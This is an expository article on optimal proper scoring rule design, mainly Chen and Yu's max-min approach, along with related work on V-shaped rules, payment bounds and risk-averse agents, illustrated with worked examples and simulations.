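# Yiling Chen and Fang-Yi Yu on optimal scoring rule design

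## The design problem: paying a forecaster to learn before reporting

Yiling Chen of Harvard University and Fang-Yi Yu of George Mason University are computer scientists who study how to pay someone for a probability forecast so that the person does some work before giving it. The payments are set by proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a payment, and it is proper if forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting what they believe. John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971 worked out the basic theory, which doesn't address whether the forecaster's belief is worth paying for.

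Chen and Yu give two examples in the 2024 revision of *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*. A conference reviewer can judge a submission by its length, the grammatical errors in its introduction and the works it cites, or can read it carefully. An expert predicting whether a published finding will replicate can go by the topic, the journal's reputation and the authors' affiliations, or can examine the study's methods. In both cases, the opinion that takes less effort may still be sincere.

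The replication case is real. The tutorial *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) describes SCORE, a programme that asked hundreds of researchers this question about 3,000 studies. Replication also fits the theory better than reviewing does, because a replication attempt produces an outcome to score against, though only a small fraction of the SCORE studies were due for an attempt. No comparable event settles whether a submission was good, and the model assumes a yes-or-no outcome.

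The principal designs and pays the score, and the agent is the forecaster. The agent starts with a prior probability for the event and can, at some cost, see a signal and update the prior to a posterior probability. In slides for a talk on the paper, Chen and Yu give this order of events: the principal announces the rule, the agent decides whether to acquire the signal and then reports a probability, the outcome becomes known, and the principal pays.

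### Every proper rule is a convex curve

Let the event be a state ω that equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and let PS(ω, x) be the payment when the agent reports probability x. The rule is proper if, for every belief x and every alternative report x′,

E[PS(ω, x)] ≥ E[PS(ω, x′)], with both expectations taken at belief x.

The inequality is weak, so a flat fee satisfies it. An agent who is paid one dollar whatever happens has no reason to lie, but also no reason to learn anything.

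Savage's representation describes all the rules that pass this test. For a fixed report x′, the expected payment is x·PS(1, x′) + (1 − x)·PS(0, x′), which is a straight line in the agent's true belief x. Each possible report gives one such line. Properness means that at belief x, the line for the honest report is at least as high as all the others. The expected score from an honest report of x, written H(x), is therefore the upper edge of these lines, so it is convex, meaning that it never bends down.

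The line for report x touches H at x, so it is the tangent there. Reading off its height at the two ends, where the event is certain and where it is impossible, gives the payments:

PS(1, x) = H(x) + H′(x)·(1 − x)

PS(0, x) = H(x) − H′(x)·x

Here H′(x) is the slope of the curve at x or, if H has a corner there, any slope that keeps the line below the curve. Wang and Yu also prove the converse, that any convex H gives a proper rule when these two equations define the payments. An agent with belief x who reports x′ expects to earn the height at x of the tangent drawn at x′. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so no report has a higher expected payment than the truthful one. Choosing a proper rule is therefore equivalent to choosing a convex function on [0, 1].

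The two standard examples are the quadratic rule and the log rule. The quadratic rule has H(x) = (2x − 1)², which gives payments of 1 − 4(1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 − 4x² if it does not. The log rule has H(x) = 1 + x log₂ x + (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which gives payments of 1 + log₂ x and 1 + log₂(1 − x) in the same two cases.

### What the signal is worth to the agent

The agent's position has two parts. One is the prior, π. The other is the experiment, σ, which gives the probability of each signal in each state of the world. Together they make up an information structure. On seeing signal s the agent applies Bayes' rule and arrives at the posterior

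X(s) = π·σ(s|1) / (π·σ(s|1) + (1 − π)·σ(s|0)).

Before looking, the agent does not know which signal it will see, so X is random. Its average is the prior, E[X] = π.

An agent who skips the work and honestly reports the prior expects H(π). One who does the work and honestly reports the posterior expects E[H(X)]. The difference is the information gain:

E[H(X)] − H(E[X]).

The gain is never negative when H is convex, by Jensen's inequality, and the agent acquires the signal when the gain exceeds the signal's cost. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) introduced this gain as the objective a scoring rule should maximise.

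In an example that Chen and Yu draw in their slides, the prior is 0.5 and the signal moves the agent's belief to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. A chord connects the points on the graph of H at 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.5, the chord's height is the agent's expected score with the signal, the curve's height is the expected score without it, and the gap between them is the gain. If H is straight from 0.2 to 0.8, there is no gap, and the signal doesn't raise the agent's expected score.

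An ordinary decision helps show why a straight stretch has this effect. Wang and Yu imagine a trip across a campus. Riding is worth 4 whatever the weather, while walking is worth 10 on a clear day and 2 in snow. If the probability of snow is p, the better choice has an expected value of max{4, 10 − 8p}, a convex function with one corner at p = 3/4. A weather report that moves the traveller's estimate of p from 0.3 to either 0.2 or 0.4 is worth nothing to them, because they would walk in every case. A report becomes valuable if it might raise the estimate above 3/4, since the traveller would then ride.

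More exactly, the gain adds up the bending of H near the prior. For a smooth H,

gain = ∫ H″(t)·w(t) dt, where w(t) = E[max(X − t, 0)] − max(π − t, 0).

When there are two possible posteriors, the weight w is tent-shaped, with its peak at the prior and zero weight outside the interval between the posteriors. If the signal moves beliefs only a little, the gain is close to half of H″(π) times the variance of X. A corner in H concentrates a finite amount of bending at a single point, and the best place for it is at the prior, where w is largest.

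### Why the payments need a limit

Doubling every payment doubles the information gain. Without some limit, any rule with a positive gain can be improved by scaling it up, so no best rule exists. For this reason, Chen and Yu (2021) call the problem meaningless without a bound in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, the preprint in which they first posed their version of it. Adding a straight line to H changes the payments but not the gain, so the principal can do this to fit a rule within whatever limit applies.

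This literature uses two limits on payments. A rule is ex-post bounded by B if every possible payment lies between 0 and B. It is ex-ante bounded by B if the expected payment for an honest report lies between 0 and B whatever the agent believes, which means 0 ≤ H(x) ≤ B for all x. The ex-post condition is stricter because both ends of every tangent to H must also lie between 0 and B. Li and colleagues used the ex-post bound, the 2021 preprint used the ex-ante bound, and the 2024 revision treats both.

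The log rule satisfies only the ex-ante condition. Its expected payment for honesty stays between 0 and 1, but an agent who reports a 1 per cent chance of something that then happens receives 1 + log₂ 0.01, or about −5.6. The loss grows without limit as the report approaches zero, even if the rule is scaled down. The quadratic rule above can also charge the agent up to 3, but a scaled-down version with H(x) = (x − ½)² + ¾ keeps every payment between 0 and 1.

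Chen and Yu use the ex-ante bound partly to compare other rules with the log rule, which they regard as one of the most important. It is a rather loose model of a budget, because it limits only the principal's average payment and assumes that the agent will pay after a badly wrong forecast. A conference chair cannot charge a reviewer, so the ex-post bound looks like the realistic one for the motivating cases.

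### Designing for the worst case

If the principal knew the agent's information structure, the task would be to find the allowed H with the largest gain for that structure. Usually the principal knows less. Chen and Yu suppose that the principal knows only a set 𝒳 of structures, one of which is the agent's, and they look for the rule whose smallest gain over the set is as large as possible:

max over allowed H of min over X in 𝒳 of E[H(X)] − H(E[X]).

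This is max-min design. In the 2021 preprint they motivate it with a teacher who wants students to grade assignments with care. The students differ in what they already believe and in what they can learn, and the teacher needs one rule that makes all of them work. The 2024 revision sorts the problem by what the principal knows:

1. Prior and experiment. The set contains a single structure.
2. The prior only. Chen and Yu suggest peer grading in a classroom, where the principal knows a student's prior but is uncertain about the quality of the student's work.
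3. The experiment only. Their example is online image labelling, where the principal can control the quality of the signal but knows nothing of the worker's background.
4. Neither. The principal has a finite list of candidate structures, or a family of them described by a formula.

For the last case, their main example is the family of ρ-correlated structures. With probability ρ the signal equals the true state, and otherwise it is an independent draw from the prior π. The posterior is ρ + (1 − ρ)π after a signal of 1 and (1 − ρ)π after a signal of 0. Such structures arise when someone learns about a coin of unknown bias. If an agent starts with a uniform belief about the bias, has watched n tosses, and may watch one more before predicting the one after that, then ρ = 1/(n + 3), so the agent learns less from each further toss. The principal knows more here than "neither" suggests, because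 once ρ is fixed, the experiment depends only on the prior, which is a single unknown number.

If the set contains even one structure whose signal never changes the agent's belief, the smallest gain is zero under every rule, so all rules tie in the max-min problem. Chen and Yu therefore keep the priors in their families at least some δ > 0 away from 0 and 1, because an agent who is already certain learns nothing from any signal.

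Chen and Yu make two choices that a reader might dispute. They ignore how common each structure is, so a principal who faces mostly one type of agent may give up a good deal of effort from that type to protect against a rare one. They also leave out the principal's benefit from a better forecast, whereas most contract theory would maximise that benefit net of payments. Instead, they treat the principal's interest as a budget and maximise effort within it. They argue that this suits jobs like conference reviewing, where the value of the whole is hard to divide among individual reports.

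### Three proper rules, one agent

In a ρ-correlated structure with prior 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, the signal moves the agent's belief to 0.625 or 0.375, each with probability one half. This example compares the quadratic and log rules with a V-shaped rule, whose H is two straight lines that meet at a single belief, the vertex. Here the vertex is at 0.5 and H(x) = 2|x − 0.5|. All three rules have an ex-ante bound of 1 and pay nothing to an agent who reports 0.5 (for the V-shaped rule, this requires a slope of zero at the vertex).

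| Rule | Payment after a report of 0.625, if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-shaped, vertex 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Quadratic | 0.4375 | −0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| Log | 0.322 | −0.415 | 0.046 |

If the signal costs the agent 0.1, only the V-shaped rule gives the agent enough incentive to acquire it. Under the other two, the agent honestly reports 0.5 and collects nothing, because acquiring the signal would mean a loss. To make the signal worth acquiring, the principal would have to raise the bound to 1.6 with the quadratic rule and to about 2.2 with the log rule.

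The tent explains the gap. Its height is 0.0625 at 0.5, where the V-shaped rule's slope jumps by 4, which gives 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The quadratic rule has a curvature of 8 everywhere between 0 and 1, and most of that curvature is at beliefs this agent will never hold.

The choice of rule matters less when the signal is stronger. With posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2, the gains are 0.6, 0.36 and about 0.28, so the agent works under all three rules. Under an ex-post bound of 1, the V-shaped rule's gain in the original example falls to 0.125, which still covers the cost, while the quadratic rule's gain falls to about 0.016.

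However, the V-shaped rule pays the same for a report of 0.625 as for one of 0.9, because both lie on the same straight piece. Honest reporting is still optimal, but other reports can be equally good, so the principal can rely on the agent only to name the more likely side. The rule's large gain also depends on placing the vertex exactly at the agent's prior.

### The 2021 and 2024 texts

Chen and Yu's work exists in two versions with different results. The 2021 preprint uses only the ex-ante bound. Its first half covers an agent who can see a single signal, and its second half covers an agent who can keep sampling indefinitely. The second half contains the theorems that the quadratic and log rules are optimal. The October 2024 revision replaces that half with the ex-post bound, the case of a known prior with an uncertain experiment, an approximation algorithm for infinite families of structures,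 and simulations. Between the two versions, Yu moved to George Mason from a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard, where Chen was his host.

The conference version follows the 2024 text, and in it Chen and Yu thank Grant Schoenebeck and anonymous reviewers for feedback on "restructuring the paper". They presented it at WINE 2024, a conference on web and internet economics held in Edinburgh from 2 to 5 December 2024. Springer published the proceedings in 2026 according to dblp's *20th WINE 2024*, and on 3 January according to the bookseller Schweitzer's entry, *Web and Internet Economics* (2026).

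## When the prior is known: V-shaped rules and the work of Hartline and colleagues

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) proved in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* that when the principal knows the agent's prior, a V-shaped rule with its vertex at the prior gives the largest information gain under the ex-post bound. Chen and Yu proved this again in their 2024 revision, extended it to the ex-ante bound and wrote out an optimal rule for each case.

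### Two chords, then a rescaling

The proof starts from any allowed rule and improves it twice. Let H be the rule's expected-score function. Mark the points on its graph above 0, π and 1, join them with two chords that meet at π, and call the result H̃. A convex curve lies on or below its chords, so H̃ is at least as high as H at every belief, and the two agree at the prior. Therefore

E[H̃(X)] − H̃(π) ≥ E[H(X)] − H(π).

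This holds whatever the posteriors are, because the chords are at least as high as the curve at each of them separately.

The new rule also respects the limit on payments. Under the ex-ante bound, this holds because chords between points at heights from 0 to B stay in that range. Under the ex-post bound, both chords must stay in that range even when extended across the full interval from 0 to 1. Because H is convex, the left chord extended to 1 ends no higher than H(1) and no lower than the tangent to H at 0, whose height at 1 was already a payment under the old rule. The same reasoning applies to the right chord extended to 0.

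It remains to find the best V. If its slopes are a on the left and b on the right, then

gain = (b − a)·E[max(X − π, 0)].

The principal controls only the jump in slope, b − a. Under the ex-ante bound, the vertex can lie at most B below the line joining the two ends of the V, and that depth equals π(1 − π)(b − a). Under the ex-post bound, the two extended lines can be at most B apart at either end, and the gaps there are (1 − π)(b − a) and π(b − a). This gives two ceilings:

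ex-ante: b − a ≤ B / (π(1 − π))

ex-post: b − a ≤ B / max{π, 1 − π}

The principal can stretch any shallower V until it reaches the ceiling, then add a straight line to bring the payments back within the bound. Chen and Yu's closed forms are the result:

ex-ante: H(x) = B(π − x)/π below the prior and B(x − π)/(1 − π) above it

ex-post: H(x) = B/2 + B|x − π| / (2·max{π, 1 − π})

Neither formula depends on the experiment, so one rule is optimal for every experiment that shares the prior. Chen and Yu state this as a theorem about the max-min problem, but it is stronger than that problem requires, because the rule is best for each of these experiments and not only for the worst one. It therefore doesn't matter that max-min design ignores how common each experiment is. The principal also doesn't need to know the agent's cost. Li and colleagues note that if the cost is private and random, the rule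 with the largest gain also maximises the chance that the agent decides to incur it.

Li and colleagues prove their version for any state between 0 and 1, such as a grade, when the agent reports its expected value. The principal then needs to know only the prior mean. They also show that asking for the mean can be a poor choice. Suppose a grade is 0 or 1 in one case out of a hundred and 0.49 or 0.51 otherwise, and anyone who reads the work learns the grade exactly. With a bound of 1, the best rule for the mean has a gain of about 0.015, because most posterior means are close to the prior mean of 0.5. Asking instead for the probability that the grade exceeds 0.5 allows a gain of 0.5.

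### Either side of a fair bet

With a prior of 0.2 and B = 1, the two closed forms give these payments:

| Bound | Low report, event happens | Low report, event does not | High report, event happens | High report, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante | −4 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Ex-post | 0 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.375 |

A report below 0.2 is low and a report above it is high. Under the ex-ante rule, the agent can take either side of a bet at the prior's odds. Winning 1 if the event fails to happen and losing 4 if it happens is a fair bet for someone who believes 0.2, and so is the opposite side. An agent who hasn't looked at the signal has an expected payoff of zero from either side, but looking at it lets the agent pick the favourable one.

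For example, the ρ-correlated signal with ρ = 0.25 raises the belief to 0.4 with probability 0.2 and otherwise lowers it to 0.15. The gain is 0.25 under the ex-ante rule and 0.05 under the ex-post rule. This fivefold advantage comes entirely from higher stakes. Multiplying every ex-post payment by 5, then subtracting 4 if the event happens and 2.125 if it does not, gives exactly the ex-ante row.

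The drawback is a large fine that diligent agents sometimes pay too. In 12 per cent of cases, an agent who acquires the signal and reports honestly still pays the fine of 4, because the signal points away from the event 80 per cent of the time and the event still happens in 15 per cent of those cases. For priors below one half, the largest fine is B(1 − π)/π, so at a prior of 1 per cent it is 99 times the bound.

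One defence of the ex-ante bound is that the expected payment for an honest report is never negative, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to refuse the contract. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, object that bounding only the expected payment allows very large payments in unlikely states. They require every payment to lie between 0 and 1. If the principal cannot collect fines, it can offer only the smaller incentive at a prior of 0.2.

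The V shape doesn't depend on fines. Li and colleagues also cap the expected payment while requiring every payment to be non-negative, and the best rule is still V-shaped.

### The same incentive for less money

The ex-post rule in the table pays an agent who does nothing 0.5 on average, ten times the incentive it creates in the example. Cheaper rules create the same incentive, because the principal can change the payment for every report in a given state by the same amount without affecting the gain. Liu and Saona give one such rule, which they credit to Li and his co-authors. At a prior of 0.2, it pays 1 for a high report if the event happens, 0.25 for a low report if it does not, and nothing otherwise. The gain is still 0.05, but an agent who does nothing now expects only 0.2.

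This rule works like giving the agent a free stake of 0.2 to spend on tickets priced at the prior. A ticket that pays 1 if the event happens costs 0.2, and one that pays 1 if it doesn't costs 0.8, so the stake buys one of the first or a quarter of the second. Liu and Saona report that the optimum keeps this form when there are more than two outcomes. The agent spends the stake on the outcomes whose probability has risen most relative to the prior, buying at most one ticket for each. The principal still has to search for the best stake size.

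Maneesha Papireddygari and Bo Waggoner (2022) study contracts with information acquisition in which the principal wants the agent to acquire the signal for the smallest expected payment. The principal knows both the information structure and the cost, and no payment can be negative. Chen and Yu informally call this the dual of their own problem, because it fixes the gain and minimises the payment, while theirs fixes the payment limit and maximises the gain. The best rules are again V-shaped. According to Li and colleagues, Luis Zermeno found the same shape in 2011 for a similar objective.

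The chord argument also shows that, if no payment is negative, a V-shaped rule with a slope jump of J must pay at least π(1 − π)J on average to an agent who stays at the prior. For a ρ-correlated signal that costs the agent c, the smallest expected payment that makes the work worthwhile is c(1 + 1/ρ). This is five times the cost when ρ = 0.25 and 21 times when ρ = 0.05. Most of this payment is what the agent could have earned without working.

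### Which side, but not how far

Like the V-shaped rule with its vertex at 0.5, both rules in the table are only weakly proper. Under either one, an agent whose posterior is 0.4 earns the same by reporting 0.21 as by reporting 0.99.

Li and colleagues reply that the principal can mix in an arbitrarily small share of a strictly proper rule, which makes the honest report the only best one and barely weakens the incentive. In the running example, suppose that 99 per cent of the payment comes from the ex-post V and 1 per cent from the quadratic rule with H(x) = (x − ½)² + ¾. The gain falls from 0.05 to 0.0496. But an agent who believes 0.4 and reports 0.9 then loses only 0.0025 on average, which gives it little reason to report accurately. A 10 per cent share raises that loss to 0.025 and lowers the gain to 0.046, which looks better for a principal who wants to use the forecast itself.

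The quadratic rule alone has a gain of 0.01 here, a fifth of the V-shaped rule's. Li and colleagues show that, across all structures in which the best rule achieves a gain of c, the quadratic rule's smallest gain is c². So when the best rule gains 0.05, the quadratic rule may gain only 0.0025.

No other rule chosen without knowing the prior can do much better. Under an ex-post bound of 1, the slope of H can rise by at most 2 between 0 and 1. If that interval is divided into ten equal parts, the slope rises by 0.2 or less in at least one of them. An agent whose two equally likely posteriors are the ends of that part gains at most 0.005, while a V-shaped rule with its kink at that agent's prior would give at least 0.025. From this kind of argument, Li and colleagues conclude that no single rule can guarantee more than 32c², so the quadratic rule is within a factor of 32 of the best guarantee.

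### Letting the agent choose the question

A grading rubric has many items, and a reader learns something about all of them from one careful reading. The usual practice is to score each item separately and add up the scores. If there are n items and the total must stay within the bound, each item can contribute only about 1/n of that bound.

Li and colleagues propose letting the agent choose, after doing the work, which item counts. The agent reports on that item, and the principal scores only that item, with a V-shaped rule that uses the whole budget. The agent still does best by picking the item with the highest expected score and reporting truthfully on it.

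Letting the agent choose which item is scored can give a larger gain than adding up separate scores, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of items. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no items, each with a prior of one half, and reading the work reveals each answer independently with probability 1/10. If the principal adds up separate scores, the gain is 0.05. If the agent chooses the item, the gain is 0.5 times the probability that the reading reveals at least one answer, or about 0.33. With a hundred items and a probability of 1/100 each, the gains are 0.005 and about 0.32.

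Letting the agent choose is optimal when the distribution of posterior means is symmetric about its centre. In general, its gain is at least one eighth of the best possible. The proof makes the distribution symmetric by reflecting it about the prior mean, which loses at most a factor of 2, and then widens the range of states to fit the reflection, which loses at most a factor of 4.

The problem arose in peer grading, where students review one another's work partly to learn from it. Li and colleagues write that classical scoring rules had failed them there. A student reads a submission and reports the probability that it meets each criterion in the rubric. Staff have already marked the same submission, and their marks serve as the outcomes. A student who doesn't read the submission can do no better than report the class average for each criterion.

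Under the choice rule, students score highest by pointing out rare mistakes. Suppose a share μ of the class meets a criterion, with μ above one half, and a student reviewer thinks a submission meets it with probability r < μ. The reviewer then expects to score ½ − r/(2μ) more than by reporting the average. For r = 0.3, this is 0.33 if 90 per cent of the class meets the criterion and 0.25 if 60 per cent does. Confirming that a submission meets the 90 per cent criterion adds only 0.06. The student who wrote the submission may benefit less than the reviewer, since the reviewer has an incentive to be careful about only one criterion.

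The instructor also needs the class averages. Li and colleagues suggest estimating them from the other submissions and describe the resulting loss of incentive as negligible. Their bound is less reassuring at classroom scale. With ten criteria and a tolerance of 0.05, it requires about 2,100 samples and still allows a loss of 0.2, while the choice rule's gain is at most 0.5. These are worst-case figures, but a V-shaped rule can provide no incentive at all if its vertex is far enough from the prior.

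### When the agent can do part of the work

In the models so far, reading is a single decision that reveals everything there is to learn. A student with a problem set, however, can do three exercises and skip the rest, and a rule that scores one answer of the student's choosing then gives little reason to do more. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*. Tasks can differ in the effort they require and in their value to the instructor, who wants the student to do the most valuable set of tasks that a total score between 0 and 1 can motivate.

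In their main model, each task has two equally likely answers, and effort reveals the right one with probability p and otherwise reveals nothing. Motivating a single task of cost c requires a budget of at least 2c/p. The rule that achieves this minimum pays 2c/p for a correct answer, c/p for "don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. If c = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the task uses 0.4 of the budget, four times the amount needed if the instructor could watch the student work.

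Finding the best rule for many tasks is computationally hard, but Hartline and colleagues show that the better of two simple rules always achieves at least a constant fraction of the optimum. One rule adds up separate scores and cuts off the total at the ends of the allowed range. It suits cases where the student succeeds at many tasks, which makes the total predictable. The other gives the full score if the student's reports pass a threshold and nothing otherwise, and suits cases where success is rare. The result also holds if the student works through the tasks one at a time and decides along the way whether to continue.

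### Agents who dislike risk

All of these rules are designed for an agent who cares only about the expected payment. In an example from Liu and Saona, a quadratic rule pays an analyst 100[1 − (r − x)²] for reporting r when the outcome is x, which is 0 or 1. If the analyst believes that x = 1 has probability 0.75, the honest report pays 93.75 or 43.75, with an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 for certain, which a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer.

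They model the agent with exponential utility, −e^(−θs) for a payment s. A larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk, and both parties know θ. The agent chooses the report that minimises the expected value of e^(−θs). A rule is proper for this agent exactly when the values of e^(−θs) are the heights at the ends of lines that touch a positive concave function G from above. The chord argument then works upside down, because the chords of a concave function lie below it and lower values of G are better for the agent. So the best G is an inverted V with its peak at the prior, and its coefficients depend only on the prior and θ.

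Cheap and expensive versions of the rule no longer tie. The incentive now depends on the ratio of E[G(X)] to G(π), so a payment that every report earns in a given state now matters. At a prior of 0.2 with θ = 1, the optimal rule pays a low report 0 if the event happens and 1 if it does not. It pays a high report 1 if the event happens and about 0.64 if it does not. An agent who does nothing values this contract at about 0.70, so the rule with the strongest incentive also pays a lot to an agent who does no work.

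Risk aversion can also strengthen the incentive. In Liu and Saona's example, the prior is 0.5, the signal moves it to 0.25 or 0.75, and the rule pays 1 for naming the right side. A risk-neutral agent would pay up to 0.25 for the signal, and a risk-averse agent with θ = log 2 would pay up to 0.263. The signal raises the average payment and makes the payment less uncertain, which a moderately risk-averse agent values. As θ grows without limit, the most the agent would pay falls to zero, because an extremely risk-averse agent considers only the worst payment, which is zero with or without the signal.

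The principal has to know θ to place the vertex at the prior. Liu and Saona also work out which rules are proper for every θ. Except when the agent reports complete certainty, the payments under such a rule must either not depend on the report or be a fixed higher amount if the outcome the agent called more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't. The second kind is a V-shaped rule with its vertex at one half. So if the agent's prior is 0.2 and the principal doesn't know how cautious the agent is, the principal can't put the vertex at the prior and still count on an honest report.

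## When the prior is unknown: computing a rule for the worst case

A V-shaped rule works only if its vertex is close enough to the agent's prior. If the vertex is at 0.5, the agent from the earlier example, with a prior of 0.2 and posteriors of 0.15 and 0.4, would bet against the event whatever the signal, and so would have no reason to look at the signal.

A principal who doesn't know the prior therefore has to bend H in several places, but the limit on payments restricts how much H can bend. In their 2024 revision, Chen and Yu show how to compute a good way to distribute the bending.

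### Two possible priors

Suppose the prior is either 0.2 or 0.8, and ρ is still 0.25. Under an ex-ante bound of 1, the best H falls from 1 to 0 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.2, stays at 0 until 0.8, and rises back to 1 as the belief reaches 1. A report below 0.2 pays 1 if the event doesn't happen and −4 if it does. A report above 0.8 pays 1 if the event happens and −4 if it doesn't. Any report in between pays nothing.

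Both types of agent gain 0.2 from the signal. If the principal knew which type it faced, the gain would be 0.25, so not knowing reduces the incentive by a fifth. A V-shaped rule with its vertex at 0.2 would give one type 0.25 and the other nothing.

No rule has a higher worst-case gain. Averaging a rule with its mirror image never lowers the smaller of the two gains, so the principal can consider only symmetric curves. A symmetric convex curve cannot rise before 0.5, so the sharpest useful turn at 0.2 is from a slope of −5 to 0.

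### The linear program

When there are more than a few structures, Chen and Yu use a linear program, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems quickly. A linear program works here because each structure's gain depends on H at only a few beliefs, the prior and the possible posteriors, so a finite set of structures involves only finitely many beliefs.

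The program takes every prior and posterior on that list and adds 0 and 1. Each belief x_k has two unknowns, the height h_k of the curve there and its slope g_k. Let p_ij be the probability that structure i leads to its jth posterior, let h_ij be the height at that posterior, and let h_i0 be the height at the prior. The program maximises a number z subject to these conditions:

- z ≤ Σ_j p_ij·h_ij − h_i0 for every structure i, so z cannot exceed the smallest gain.
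- h_l ≥ h_k + g_k·(x_l − x_k) for every pair of beliefs, so no point lies below the tangent at another point. This is what makes the curve convex.
- Under the ex-ante bound, 0 ≤ h_k ≤ B. Under the ex-post bound, the two payments h_k + g_k·(1 − x_k) and h_k − g_k·x_k must both lie between 0 and B.

The beliefs and probabilities are known numbers, so every condition is linear in the unknowns. To turn the solution into a full rule, Chen and Yu draw the tangent at each point and set H at each belief to the value of the highest line there. They also include a horizontal line at the smallest h_k, because two tangents could otherwise cross below zero between neighbouring points. H is therefore piecewise linear.

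Restricting the search in this way does not exclude a better solution, because the heights and slopes of any allowed convex curve, however smooth, satisfy the program's conditions and give the same gains. When Chen and Yu ran the program for ρ = 0.1 and priors at multiples of 0.1, the corners of H were at the priors, where bending raises the gain most. They also extend the program to events with more than two outcomes under the ex-ante bound.

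### From a grid of priors to all priors

An unknown prior could be any number from δ to 1 − δ, so the set of structures is infinite. Chen and Yu keep only the priors that are multiples of 1/N, solve the program for those, and use the resulting rule for every prior.

Suppose that, under every allowed rule, moving from any prior to a nearby grid prior changes the gain by at most ε. Then the computed rule's worst gain over all priors is at most ε below its worst gain on the grid. On the grid, its worst gain is at least as high as that of the rule that is best for all priors. That best rule's worst gain on the grid is at least as high as its worst gain over all priors, because the grid contains only some of the priors. So the computed rule's worst gain over all priors is within ε of the best possible.

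Chen and Yu use two lemmas to find ε. The first bounds how much the gain can differ between two distributions of posteriors, using the earth mover's distance between them. If each distribution is pictured as piles of earth along the line from 0 to 1, this distance is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is mass times distance carried. Under the ex-post bound, the slope of H at x lies between −B and B, because it is the difference between the two payments for reporting x. If the distributions are a distance d apart, E[H(X)] therefore changes by at most Bd. The prior is the average posterior, so it moves by at most d, and H(π) also changes by at most Bd. The gain therefore changes by at most 2Bd.

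The second lemma bounds the earth mover's distance by the total variation distance between the information structures themselves. This distance is easy to calculate. It is half the sum, over all combinations of signal and state, of the absolute difference between their probabilities under the two structures. The proof uses one hypothetical agent for each structure, and the two agents see the same signal as often as possible. Their signals rarely differ, and when they match, the agents' posteriors are usually close.

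As printed, the second lemma bounds the earth mover's distance by the total variation distance, but the proof gives a bound of three times that distance, and the smaller constant is wrong in general. Suppose an agent sees signal A half the time, and only when the event does not happen. Otherwise the agent sees signal B, which leaves the agent 98 per cent sure of the event. Moving the 0.01 of probability on "B and no event" to "A and event" gives a total variation distance of 0.01 but an earth mover's distance of about 0.029.

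The error is minor, because a grid three times as fine restores the guarantee. For ρ-correlated structures, the original grid is enough, because the earth mover's distance between two of them is exactly the difference between their priors.

For a fixed experiment, the total variation distance between two structures equals the difference between their priors. Every prior is within 1/N of a grid prior, so the lemma as printed gives an error of at most 2B/N. To keep the error within a tolerance ε, the proof takes N to be at least 2B/ε, which is 200 when B = 1 and ε = 0.01. The main text gives B/(2ε), a quarter of the proof's bound.

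Under the ex-ante bound, H can be much steeper near 0 and 1, and its slope at a small belief x can have a magnitude as large as B/x. The first lemma then has an extra factor L, where L is large enough for all posteriors to lie between 1/L and 1 − 1/L. The grid has to be finer as the priors get closer to certainty.

### Four rules in simulation

Chen and Yu compared the computed rule with the log rule, the quadratic rule and the V-shaped rule with its vertex at 0.5. They used the ex-ante bound with B = 1 and ρ-correlated structures with priors from 0.01 to 0.99. They computed their rule on a grid with N = 50 and tested all four rules on a finer grid with N = 1,000.

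| Rule | Worst-case gain, ρ = 0.25 | Worst-case gain, ρ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computed, N = 50 | 0.0149 | 0.0000577 |
| Log | 0.0094 | 0.000276 |
| Quadratic | 0.0024 | 0.0000248 |
| V-shaped, vertex 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the quadratic rule, H(x) = (2x − 1)², so the gain is four times the variance of the posterior. The two posteriors are ρ apart and have probabilities π and 1 − π, so the gain is 4ρ²π(1 − π). This is smallest at the extreme priors, where it equals 0.002475 for the stronger signal and 0.00002475 for the weaker one.

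With ρ = 0.25, both posteriors are on the same side of the V-shaped rule's vertex for every prior below 1/3 or above 2/3, so the gain there is zero. With ρ = 0.025, the gain is zero everywhere except between about 0.487 and 0.513. At a prior of 0.5, the same rule has a gain of ρ, far more than any of the other rules. If the principal knows the prior, the best ex-ante gain is ρ at every prior, so not knowing it reduces the gain much more here than in the example with two types.

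The log rule does well because its incentive is nearly even across priors. The gain is approximately half the rule's curvature at the prior π times the variance ρ²π(1 − π). The curvature at π is 1/(π(1 − π) ln 2), so the prior cancels out and the gain is ρ²/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72ρ². For ρ = 0.025, this is about 0.00045 at most priors. The approximation fails for priors near 0 and 1, where beliefs can change by a large factor. At a prior of 0.01, an agent's belief can more than triple, and the gain drops to the 0.000276 in the table.

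At ρ = 0.25, the computed rule's worst gain was 0.0341 on its own grid and 0.0149 on the finer one. Much of this drop may come from the edge of the grid. The smallest prior on the coarse grid is 0.02, so the program left out an agent with prior 0.01. That agent gets the encouraging signal half as often as one with prior 0.02 and, unless H has a corner below 0.02, gains at most half as much.

The shape of the best rule also depends on the kind of signal. Chen and Yu tried a signal that is right with the same probability whatever the prior. If that probability is 0.625, the signal moves a prior of 0.5 to 0.375 or 0.625, but a prior of 0.05 only to about 0.03 or 0.08. Agents with priors near 0 or 1 barely change their beliefs, so the computed H bends more there to motivate them and looks more like a U than a V.

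### Why the log rule wins at low correlation

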